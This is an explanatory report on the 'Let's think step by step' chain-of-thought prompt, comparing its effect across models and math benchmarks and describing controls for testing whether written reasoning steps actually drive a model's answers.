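On GSM8K, voting added 27 points to the trigger's score and cut the worked examples' lead from 14 points to 4. It also raised accuracy on SVAMP by 17 points, although the trigger alone had added nothing there. Greedy decoding probably produced a poor chain of thought on many SVAMP problems that the model could solve.

The difference between 12.5 and 70.1 includes the effect of voting as well as the trigger, because the model answered each problem once directly but generated 40 chains for it. A fair comparison would also use voting for the direct answers, but Kojima and colleagues didn't report one.

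Sampling 40 chains also produces about 40 times as much output as sampling one. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10, since accuracy usually levels off quickly. Their run with the trigger on GSM8K reached 69.2%, against the 70.1% that Kojima and colleagues reported, a difference of about 12 problems. Since the chains are random, small differences between runs are expected.

### Model size and training

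The trigger sentence worked only on the largest models of 2022. The next table gives MultiArith scores for some of the 17 models that Kojima and colleagues tested.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Trigger | 8 examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 (curie) | 6.7 billion | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| OPT | 13 billion | 3.7% | 2.2% | not reported |
| Original GPT-3 (davinci) | 175 billion | 3.3% | 19.0% | 44.3% |
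| text-curie-001 | not published | 4.3% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| text-davinci-001 | not published | 8.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | not published | 17.7% | 78.7% | 93.0% |

In models known to have 13 billion parameters or fewer, the trigger changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +0.9 points. The largest increase was about five more correct answers out of 600 problems. The three smaller instruction-trained GPT-3 models did no better.

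On the problem about Adam's boxes of candy, the smallest GPT-3 model repeated the question over and over. The 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote what looked like a worked solution, but it multiplied 4 by 4 for the chocolates and 5 by 5 for the caramels and answered 41. The 175-billion-parameter model added the 2 boxes and 5 boxes, multiplied by 4, and got the correct answer, 28.

The gain grew more gradually with model size on GSM8K. The trigger raised PaLM's accuracy from 2.1% to 2.4% at 8 billion parameters, from 7.0% to 10.5% at 62 billion, and from 12.5% to 43.0% at 540 billion. The gain at 62 billion is small but about three standard errors, so it is probably real. Wei and colleagues had estimated that worked examples start to help at around 100 billion parameters, and these figures suggest a gradual increase more than a sharp threshold.

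Model size and further training both made a large difference. The original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 19.0% with the trigger but 44.3% with worked examples, so it could often solve the problems when the prompt showed the kind of working to produce. With text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, the trigger beat the examples by 11 points. Instruction training may have made the model better at responding to a sentence like "Let's think step by step".

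The comparison can't show which part of the training produced this result. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of its instruction-trained models, though Wei and colleagues presumed that text-davinci-002 had 175 billion parameters, the same as the original GPT-3. Kojima and colleagues knew that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were trained on different data, but they did not know the details. The later model may have seen more worked solutions, which would need to be tested separately.

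The size limit is also out of date. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), chain of thought has been working in smaller and smaller models as developers train models for it. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, scored more than 93% on GSM8K in Verma's test, over twice PaLM 540B's score with the trigger in 2022.

### What can still be rerun

Nobody can now repeat the main experiment through OpenAI's service. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002 on January 4, 2024, along with text-davinci-001, the original GPT-3 models, the smaller instruction-trained models, and text-davinci-003, which the Plan-and-Solve researchers had used. The replacements it recommended, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002, were due to shut down on September 28, 2026. They were different models, so their results could not have confirmed or refuted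 the 2022 figures.

PaLM 540B was not publicly available even in 2022. Researchers can still check that the trigger did not help the five small open models that Kojima and colleagues tested (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, T0 and OPT), but they have to rely on the published record for the 17.7% and 78.7% accuracies.

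## What the prompt adds to models that already show their work

The models that replaced text-davinci-002 usually write out a solution to a word problem even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. For most of them, adding "Let's think step by step" to the bare question raises accuracy on GSM8K by a few percentage points at most.

### ChatGPT in 2023

In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on the six sets of word problems with three prompts. The first contained the question and the 2022 answer prompt, with no separate step for working. The second contained only the question, and the third added the trigger sentence to the question. For the second and third, they prompted ChatGPT again to get the final answer.

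| Set | Answer prompt only | Bare question | Trigger sentence | Gain over answer prompt | Gain over bare question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 87.8% | 90.7% | 89.8% | 2.0 | −0.9 |
| AddSub | 86.3% | 87.3% | 81.8% | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| MultiArith | 79.0% | 91.8% | 96.0% | 17.0 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | 44.0% | 75.8% | 74.4% | 30.4 | −1.4 |
| AQuA-RAT | 31.1% | 53.5% | 53.9% | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| SVAMP | 76.7% | 81.1% | 78.1% | 1.4 | −3.0 |

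On GSM8K, the trigger raised ChatGPT's score by 30.4 points over the answer prompt alone, almost the same as its gain for text-davinci-002 (30.3). The close match is partly luck, since a chat model treats the answer prompt as a request and may write some working anyway. But it suggests that written working still helped ChatGPT a lot, even though the model no longer needed the trigger to produce it.

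Across the six sets, the trigger had no consistent effect on ChatGPT's accuracy compared with the bare question. On MultiArith it cut the error rate from 8.2% to 4.0%, a gain of about three standard errors. The loss of 22 problems on AddSub is just over two standard errors, and the losses on SingleEq and GSM8K are small enough to be noise. Chen and colleagues concluded that the trigger no longer helps ChatGPT with arithmetic, which is a little too strong given the MultiArith result.

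### Why the models write steps unasked

Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on arithmetic problems paired with an instruction to work step by step, so that the model now does so even without the instruction. As support, they cited OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the company says it mixed problems from the MATH and GSM8K training sets into that model's training data.

Their results on other tasks fit this idea. When asked to join the last letters of several words, ChatGPT scored 2.6% on the bare question and 70.4% with the trigger, so it had not acquired a general habit of working things out. Still, outside testing can't distinguish the effects of a memorised instruction from those of ordinary exposure to maths texts, which tend to include the working.

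Later comparisons of models before and after instruction training give more direct evidence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) compares the instruction-trained version of Google's Gemma-2-9B with the base version, which has only learned to continue text. On GSM8K, the base version scored 50%, or 76% with worked examples in the prompt, while the instruction-trained version scored 86.5%. The examples closed most of the gap in accuracy, but the base version still did not set out its answers in numbered steps. This habit seems to come mainly from instruction training.

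### Small gains over the bare question

Pushkin and colleagues compared results on all of GSM8K with and without the trigger sentence, using greedy decoding. They placed the trigger at the start of the model's reply, as was done in 2022.

| Model | Bare problem | Trigger sentence | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 | 20% |
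| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 | 43% |

A gain of 2.3 points is about 30 problems, or two to three standard errors by Wang's rule for paired scores, so it is probably real. The gain is small partly because models given only the question on GSM8K nearly always write out their working anyway, as the comparison of baselines showed.

Llama probably gains more because it often gives an answer before working through the problem. One problem mixes 9 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water with 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water, and asks for the total water. Mathstral worked through six numbered steps to the correct answer, 15. Llama opened with "16 liters", then calculated 6 + 9 = 15, but rejected that result and returned to 16. With the trigger sentence already in place, the reply can't open with a number. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to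 bring out the difference, and Llama solves others correctly without the trigger sentence.

GPT-4o's results are similar to Mathstral's and Qwen's. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, the trigger raised GPT-4o's score on 100 GSM8K problems from 88 to 93, and GPT-4o mini's from 86 to 91. Even if GPT-4o lost no correct answers with the trigger, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 16. Some of the five-point gain may also come from scoring. The trigger prompt asked for a clearly stated final answer and the bare question did not. When the scoring program found no marked answer, it took the last number, so it takes 40 from a reply ending "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)". On a sample of 500 problems, *FOR-Prompting* (2025) reports 92% for GPT-4o with a single plain prompt and 94% with a chain-of-thought prompt.

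A longer prompt can lower accuracy. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* also tested a prompt with rules to use only the numbers in the problem and no outside knowledge. GPT-4o solved 97 of the 100 problems with the rules and 93 with the trigger, which is weak evidence that the rules help. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.00% with the rules and 96.36% with the trigger, a difference of 31 problems, too large to be chance.

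The pattern also holds for a model that doesn't write from left to right. A diffusion language model fills in the tokens of its reply over several passes, in an order that can vary. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested one such model on 247 GSM8K questions. The model scored 45.7% when told to give only the answer and 77.7% when told only to finish with "The answer is" and the number. Adding the trigger sentence to the second instruction gave 72.9%. That 12-problem difference is within the noise, and the trigger came out slightly ahead under two settings that restricted the order in which the model filled in tokens. Even without the trigger, the instruction about the ending had produced reasoning in 96.4% of replies.

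### Worked examples can now lower the score

In 2022, prompting with eight worked examples scored 8 points higher on GSM8K than prompting with the trigger sentence. But when Pushkin and colleagues put up to 16 random examples from the GSM8K training set in the prompt, Mathstral never scored above 74.2%, almost 10 points below its score when given only the problem.

Qwen's loss with these examples is smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text gives its best score with them as 83.4%, but the paper's table includes 87.6%, for four examples scored with a second prompt. That is 1 point below Qwen's score on the bare problem and 3.3 points below its score with the trigger. Llama's best score with examples was 80.3%, far above its 67.3% on the bare problem and about level with its score with the trigger.

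Pushkin and colleagues argue that examples guide a model towards writing steps but also distract it, because it has to imitate someone else's style. They tested this by replacing the human solutions with ones the model had written itself. With eight examples, this raised Mathstral's score from 74.2% to 83.3%, which is good evidence that the style of the examples caused most of the loss. When the model had written its examples with the help of the trigger sentence, it scored 85.5%, still just below the 86.1% it reached with the trigger and no examples. Llama did gain from such examples, scoring 84.4% with sixteen of them, 3 points more than with the trigger alone.

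Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing the examples, and none restored the advantage that examples once gave stronger models. The best occasionally beat the prompt without examples by about 0.2 percentage points on GSM8K, or roughly three problems.

They also tested whether the examples were too simple for strong models by replacing them with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and by Qwen2.5-Max. The new examples did better than the traditional ones but seldom better than no examples. When the researchers overwrote half the words in the examples with "XXX", accuracy barely changed in most settings, so the models probably made little use of the examples.

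Leaving out worked examples doesn't always lower accuracy. Across nine models and 100 GSM8K problems, *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports 89.57% accuracy with eight worked examples and 89.86% with none. Testers using a current chat model can leave the examples out unless the model is very small.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models already think step by step without being told to. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, left this instruction out of their prompts for these models and noted that OpenAI's guide to prompting o1 recommends omitting it.

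Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly without explanation. They used 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each one 25 times. The step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. It also made replies take 20% to 80% longer.

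These questions test scientific knowledge more than arithmetic, so the figures don't transfer to word problems. But the effect is small because a reasoning model thinks first even when told to answer directly, and this also applies to word problems. The effect is likely to be even smaller on GSM8K, where these models already make few errors.

For models without built-in reasoning, the prompt raised average accuracy by up to 13.5% compared with asking for a direct answer, but it had little effect on models that already reasoned by default. It also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 got right on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. A small drop in accuracy can lower this share a lot. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt gets all 25 right about 78% of the time, but this falls to about 60% if the chance is 98%.

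Removing a model's thinking shows how much it contributes. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tested three models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen models on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Such models write their thinking between an opening and a closing marker. The researchers supplied both markers themselves, with either nothing or a sentence such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" between them, so the model went straight to its visible answer.

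| Model size | GSM8K accuracy, thinking | Tokens | GSM8K accuracy, thinking skipped | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 85.7% | 2,455 | 72.7% | 261 |
| 7 billion | 92.3% | 1,687 | 87.6% | 268 |
| 32 billion | 95.8% | 1,453 | 95.9% | 1,280 |

The smallest model lost 13 points, or about 171 problems. Its replies still averaged 261 tokens, enough for a short worked solution, so 72.7% is its accuracy with a short chain of thought, not a direct-answer score. The 32-billion-parameter model lost nothing because it hardly shortened its replies. It presumably moved its chain of thought into the visible answer, and its result doesn't show whether it needs one.

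Long thinking uses many tokens, so Tan and colleagues also tried to predict which problems didn't need it. The prompt-based methods did little better than chance on GSM8K. With the 7-billion-parameter model, one of them skipped thinking on 73% of problems, lost 2.8 points and used 691 tokens on average. Skipping thinking on a random 73% would lose about 3.4 points and use about 650 tokens.

Anyone testing a reasoning model should also check the decoding settings. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes a DeepSeek reasoning model that scored between 38% and 44% on 100 GSM8K questions with three different prompt layouts, far below the model's published results. The paper attributes the gap to greedy decoding, since the published scores come from sampling with some randomness.

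### How little room GSM8K has left

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 leading models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on GSM8K. The average score was 94.85%. In a separate run with one attempt per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.12% and GPT-5 scored 96.66%.

Those two scores mean 38 and 44 wrong answers, and both models missed 28 of the same problems. If their errors were independent, they would have shared one or two. Most of the shared errors probably come from the problems themselves. When the researchers rewrote the problems and computed the answers with a program, the share that both models missed fell from 2.12% to 0.76%. Without the 28 shared problems, Gemini has about 10 errors left and GPT-5 about 16, so no prompt could add much more than 1 point to either score.

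To find faulty problems, Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 GSM8K problems to many models and inspected by hand every problem that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 as badly written and corrected one answer. One of the faulty problems starts with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls". In one SVAMP problem, the question is how many bags of cookies there are, though the text already gives the number as 14. The answer key has 2, so a model that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong.

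Estimates of the error rate in GSM8K's test set vary with the method. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong answers among 1,000 test problems, or 2%, but its check covered only the problems where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the answer key. GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of the whole test set, has 1,209 problems according to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026), 110 fewer than the original. That is an 8% reduction, close to the 9% that Vendrow and colleagues found in their sample. A model can still score above 92% on the original because it often interprets an ambiguous question the same way as the person who wrote the answer.

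On average, the models made 10.1 errors on the original 300 problems and 5.2 on the cleaned set, so about half of their apparent errors came from flaws in the test. On SVAMP, the share was 77%. When accuracy is already near its maximum, these flaws hide gains, because the trigger can't fix an error in the answer key. They also add noise, since a small change of wording may switch a model from one reading of an ambiguous question to the other.

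A tester can correct for this without rerunning the models by matching the saved outputs to GSM8K-Platinum by problem text and scoring them against its answers. The older sets are of little use for testing current models. The trigger once added 61 points on MultiArith, but when Vendrow and colleagues tested 24 models on 171 cleaned problems from that set, 16 made no errors and the other eight made one or two each.

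Some real errors remain, and many have little to do with missing steps. In one GSM8K problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She invites 16 friends, and bags cost $2 each. With the trigger sentence, GPT-4o wrote out its steps in full but applied the 0.75 twice, first to get 12 guests and then to get 9 bags, so it answered $18 instead of $24. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also writing out its steps in full, divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus, got exactly 737, and then rounded up to 738.

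### When the prompt is still worth running

Base models have no trained habit of showing their work, but the trigger's effect on them is hard to predict. It more than doubled PaLM 2-L's score on GSM8K. *LightReasoner* (2025) reports that the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 38.4% with a step-by-step prompt, below the 42.5% it scored with a plain "Question" and "Answer" layout. The instruction-trained version scored 84.8% with the step-by-step prompt and 56.5% with the plain layout. For a base model, it therefore makes sense to compare the plain layout, the trigger and a few worked examples. The examples will probably do best on many models, as they did for Gemma.

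Comparisons between a base model and its trained version need care. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that, with a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, Qwen3-8B's base version scored 97.65% on GSM8K and its trained version 67.93%. These scores count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right, so 67.93% is implausibly low. The output format probably caused most of the gap, because the trained models had to reply in JSON, a strict data format, and the trained version scored 96.06% when given eight examples to copy.

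Small and older instruction-trained models can still gain a lot from the prompt, as Llama-3.1-8B did. Meincke and colleagues also recommend it for models that don't reason by default. The quickest check is to read roughly 50 replies to questions asked without the prompt. If the model nearly always shows its work before answering, the prompt will probably add 2 or 3 points at most. If it often states the answer first, the prompt is worth a full test.

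The prompt is also useful when someone has to read the working, such as a teacher checking a method or an auditor looking for the wrong step. When told only how to finish, the diffusion model wrote reasoning in 96.4% of replies, leaving about 9 of 250 without any. With the trigger, all 250 contained reasoning. Asking for steps makes a reasoning model that hides its thinking write a visible solution, but the model may already have reached its answer before writing it.

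## Testing whether the written steps matter or only their form

A model can write sound steps and give the right answer without using the steps to get it, and its accuracy score is the same either way. To find out whether the steps matter, an evaluator has to change the chain of thought, or the examples that led to it, and see whether the answers change.

### Why intermediate text can help

Nearly all the language models in this report are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers to choose each token. Each layer can build on the results of the one before. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it produces a token, and this limit is the same however hard the problem is.

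Writing out the steps gets around this limit. To answer the problem about James's plane directly, the model has to find the yearly rent, double it, and add both amounts to the price before it writes the first digit of 330,000. If it first writes that the rent is $60,000, it can use that figure from the text when it chooses later tokens, and all its layers are free for the next operation.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that written steps can reduce the size of network needed for two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving sets of linear equations. They worked with remainders after division by a prime, so that every number fits in one token. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot directly answer all sufficiently long expressions unless its width grows faster than any power of their length.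 This limit rests on an unproved assumption in complexity theory that most specialists accept. With written steps, a network with five layers and a constant width is enough, because it can carry out one operation per step and copy down the rest of the expression.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved the more general result that a fixed-depth network writing T tokens can compute anything a circuit of T simple logic gates can. They also showed that a chain adds almost nothing if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion.

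Both groups also trained small networks. Feng and colleagues generated a million training problems for each dataset. Three-layer networks solved nearly all the test problems when the training data included the steps. When it included only the answers, accuracy was mostly below 60%, even for deeper networks.

These results describe what a network could compute with the right parameters, but they don't show that a given language model has those parameters or uses the steps it writes. Feng and colleagues also leave open how a prompt triggers the steps. The limit applies only to long problems. A MultiArith problem takes two operations, which should fit easily within a large model's layers, so text-davinci-002's 17.7% accuracy when answering directly probably reflects what the model had learned more than this limit.

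*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) offers a different explanation, treating answering as a choice among many possible answers, with an error that grows with the number of options. A chain of thought splits one large choice into several smaller ones, which lowers the total error up to an optimal number of steps. If a choice has too few options, splitting it increases the error. That would fit the lack of gain on one-step sets such as AddSub, where there is little to split.

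### Six controls

The table lists six ways to test whether the steps matter, and the kind of prompt that researchers used for each.

| Control | Prompt in the published tests | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the chains behind correct answers | Trigger sentence; worked examples | Lucky answers after faulty steps |
| Borrow worked examples from another task | Worked examples | That examples of any kind of reasoning will do |
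| Put invalid steps in the worked examples | Worked examples | That the model learns the method from the examples |
| Cut the chain short or insert a mistake | Trigger sentence | That the answer was settled before the chain |
| Reword the chain | Trigger sentence | That the exact wording produces the gain |
| Replace the chain with filler | Trigger sentence; examples with answers only | That extra tokens alone produce the gain |

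The second and third controls change the examples in a prompt, so they don't work on a zero-shot prompt, which has none. Their results are only indirect evidence about the trigger sentence.

### Reading the chains

Kojima and colleagues randomly picked 50 of text-davinci-002's correct MultiArith answers and read the chain of thought for each. They judged the steps correct in 47, or 94%. With a sample of 50, the true share could be from about 84% to 98%. For few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, the steps were correct in 49 of 50.

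If 6% of the 472 correct answers followed faulty steps, about 28 were lucky. The trigger sentence added 366 correct answers, so luck explains very little of the gain. But readers can't tell from the steps whether the model needed them, since a model that already had the answer could also write a sound solution.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, partly automated the reading of the model's chains for GSM8K, whose answer key includes worked solutions. Their program counted how many of the key's intermediate results appeared in the chain. In the problem about James's plane, these would include the $60,000 rent and the $120,000 fuel bill. With eight worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002's chains contained 43.9% of the key's intermediate results, and 48.5% of its final answers were correct.

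A count like this can miss sound solutions. A model could add James's rent and fuel to get $15,000 a month, multiply by 12 and add the price, which gives the right total without writing either number. A low count is a reason to read the chain, but it doesn't prove the chain is wrong.

### Borrowing examples from another task

Kojima and colleagues found that placing common-sense examples before arithmetic problems raised accuracy over direct answers by 9.5 points on AQuA-RAT and 9.3 on MultiArith. Matched examples raised it by 16.6 and 70.5 points, so the common-sense examples produced 57% of that gain on AQuA-RAT and 13% on MultiArith.

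Kojima and colleagues attribute the difference to the answer format, which the borrowed examples share only with AQuA-RAT. They suggest that models use examples mostly to infer the repeated format. The format probably explains some of the difference, but the borrowed examples also contain no calculations for the model to imitate. A cleaner test would also borrow examples from a task that has numeric answers but no arithmetic, so that only one of these two factors changes. The AQuA-RAT gain is only about 24 problems, or two to three standard errors.

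### Examples with invalid steps

Wang, Min and colleagues studied the effect of worked examples that contain invalid reasoning. In one of their examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. In the invalid version, the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39 are left. The 6 has no basis in the problem, but the final answer is still correct.

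"Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting: An Empirical Study of What Matters" rewrote all the examples with invalid steps and tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems. It also tested examples that started from valid steps but had either the numbers or the words around them shuffled or replaced with unrelated ones.

| Worked examples | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
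| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Numbers in the wrong order | 35.8% |
| Words in the wrong order | 25.8% |
| Numbers and words in the wrong order | 23.1% |
| Numbers unrelated to the question | 27.5% |
| Words unrelated to the question | 32.8% |
| Numbers and words unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

The paper says that invalid steps keep over 80% of the performance (39.5 divided by 48.5). That figure includes the 15.4% that the model scores without any steps. Invalid steps keep 73% of the gain over that score.

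The remaining loss is too large to be due to chance. On 196 problems, only one of the two prompts gave the correct answer. The prompt with valid examples was correct on 134 of these and the prompt with invalid examples on 62, a gap of 72. If validity made no difference, chance would typically produce a gap of about 14.

Wang, Min and colleagues read the model's own chains and found that they did not copy the bad reasoning. Almost all the chains that reached a correct answer used valid steps. So the model did not learn how to solve the problems from the examples, which seem mainly to have shown it that a solution starts from the facts in the question and that each step follows the last.

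This result concerns the form of the examples in the prompt, so it does not show that the model's own steps can be incorrect without harming its answers. It is consistent with the success of the trigger sentence, which supplies no method.

### Cutting the chain short or adding a mistake

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the tests closest to the two-round method for their paper *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used an Anthropic chat model with 175 billion parameters and gave it no worked examples. They began its reply with "Let's think step by step" and asked for the single most likely answer in a second prompt. Of their eight multiple-choice tasks, only AQuA-RAT consists of word problems.

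In the first test, researchers cut each chain after every sentence in turn, starting with no chain at all, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the answer is the same however early the cut comes, the model had probably settled on it before writing the steps. In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued the chain from there.

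Each test has a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means the answer never changed and a higher score means it depended more on the chain. The table shows four of the eight tasks. LogiQA contains logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, MMLU covers 57 mostly academic subjects, and ARC Easy contains school science questions.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
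|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On AQuA-RAT, the model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer without one more than 60% of the time. Answers given partway through the chain also seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences. On ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the model would usually have given the same answer without it.

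One AQuA-RAT problem says that 30% of all Huhulians own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and chose the correct option, 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the chain to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. It followed the edited chain even though the question still gave the figure as 24%.

The researchers estimate that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, so some were probably harmless, which would make the scores slightly too low. Cutting the chain makes the scores too high, because it removes the last sentence, which often states the chosen option.

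Evaluators need both the score and the gain, because a high score doesn't mean that the chain helps. LogiQA, for example, has the second-highest scores of the eight tasks but gained only one point from the chain.

These numbers may not hold for current models. On seven of the eight tasks, writing a chain changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion model. Lanham and colleagues also tested sums of 2 to 16 numbers and found that models depended less on the chain when they were larger or the sums were easier. GSM8K is now easy enough that Qwen4-Max got 90.2% of a sample right without writing any steps first, so cutting its chains short would probably change few of its answers.

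A tester with a strong model should use problems that the model gets right with a chain and wrong without one, because problems it can answer directly will hide the effect of the written steps. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which corrupts individual steps in arithmetic, logic and bracket-matching problems, also keeps only the samples with correct final answers, so that poor reasoning isn't confused with failure at the task.

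Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the chains without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every task. This is the most direct test of surface formatting, because the steps keep their meaning but lose their stock phrases. The result suggests that the particular phrases contributed little, at least for the model tested.

### Replacing the chain with filler

A chain of thought also gives the network more tokens to process before it answers, and the network might use them for computation unrelated to the written steps. An evaluator can test this by replacing the chain with meaningless text of the same length.

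Tests in 2022 found that a row of dots did not help LaMDA and that irrelevant trigger sentences did not help text-davinci-002. Lanham and colleagues replaced chains with repeated dots, varying the number from zero to the length of the longest chain collected for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight tasks, and it fell slightly on some. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a 2023 study from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

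Filler can help in principle. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that small, specially trained networks can do as well with dots as with written steps on certain artificial tasks. The network has access to the problem at each dot, so it can compute something there and use the result when it produces the answer. But the dots themselves carry no partial results. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves how much this can limit filler on one task, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. For an idealised transformer, the number of dots needed grows faster than any power of the string's length, while the number of written steps needed grows only in proportion to the length.

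Newer models gave different results. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested direct answers on two sets of problems. He gave the models ten examples with answers only and told them to answer each test problem immediately. The filler was a count placed after the problem, such as "1 2 3" up to 100. In another version, he repeated the problem several times instead. The table gives some results on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

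| Model | Direct answer | After counting to 100 | With the problem written ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.8% |

The older OpenAI models gained nothing, which agrees with the 2023 results. Counting raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 12 points, but it cut Gemini 3 Pro's by 21 points and barely changed GPT-5.2's. Repeating the problem was more reliable.

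On 907 mostly easy competition problems, filler text that counted to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%. Rows of dots and Latin placeholder text worked about as well, so the content of the filler hardly mattered. The filler prompt told the model that the extra tokens gave it space to process the problem, and that sentence might have helped by itself. But repeating the problem without that sentence raised accuracy just as much, which makes this explanation less likely.

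With its normal reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems. Filler therefore produced about 6 of the 45 percentage points that written reasoning added. Some models now use extra tokens for silent computation, but most of the gain comes from the written steps. Greenblatt found that filler also helps on word problems, though possibly only with their arithmetic.

Filler made of long rows of dots looks unlike anything in a model's training text, so it might lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the missing steps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "..." for more reliable measurements. This shows whether the answer depends on the chain, but not whether extra tokens help, because it adds almost none. To test that, a tester should use more than one kind of long filler and also try repeating the problem.

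### Calculation or template

If written steps help by storing partial results, they should help most on problems that require calculation. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that tested chain-of-thought prompting against direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without it and 56.8% with it.

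"To CoT or Not to CoT?" tested 14 models on 20 datasets, mainly with zero-shot prompts modelled on the 2022 method. Chain-of-thought prompts improved accuracy over direct answers by up to 66.9 percentage points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but the gains were close to zero on most tests of common sense and reading comprehension. Few-shot prompts gave a similar pattern. A check found that the direct answers came early in the replies, so it is less likely that the models inflated the baseline by writing out steps first.

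On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from questions where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. But the sign sometimes appears only in the reply, after the model has already identified the question as one that needs an equation, so the figure shows where the gains occur more clearly than why.

Another experiment separated planning a solution from carrying it out. With a few worked examples in the prompt, each model turned a GSM8K problem into a short Python program. For James's plane, the program would set out the rent, the fuel and the total without calculating them. In one version the model then gave the answer directly from the program, in another it worked through the program step by step, and in a third a computer ran the program.

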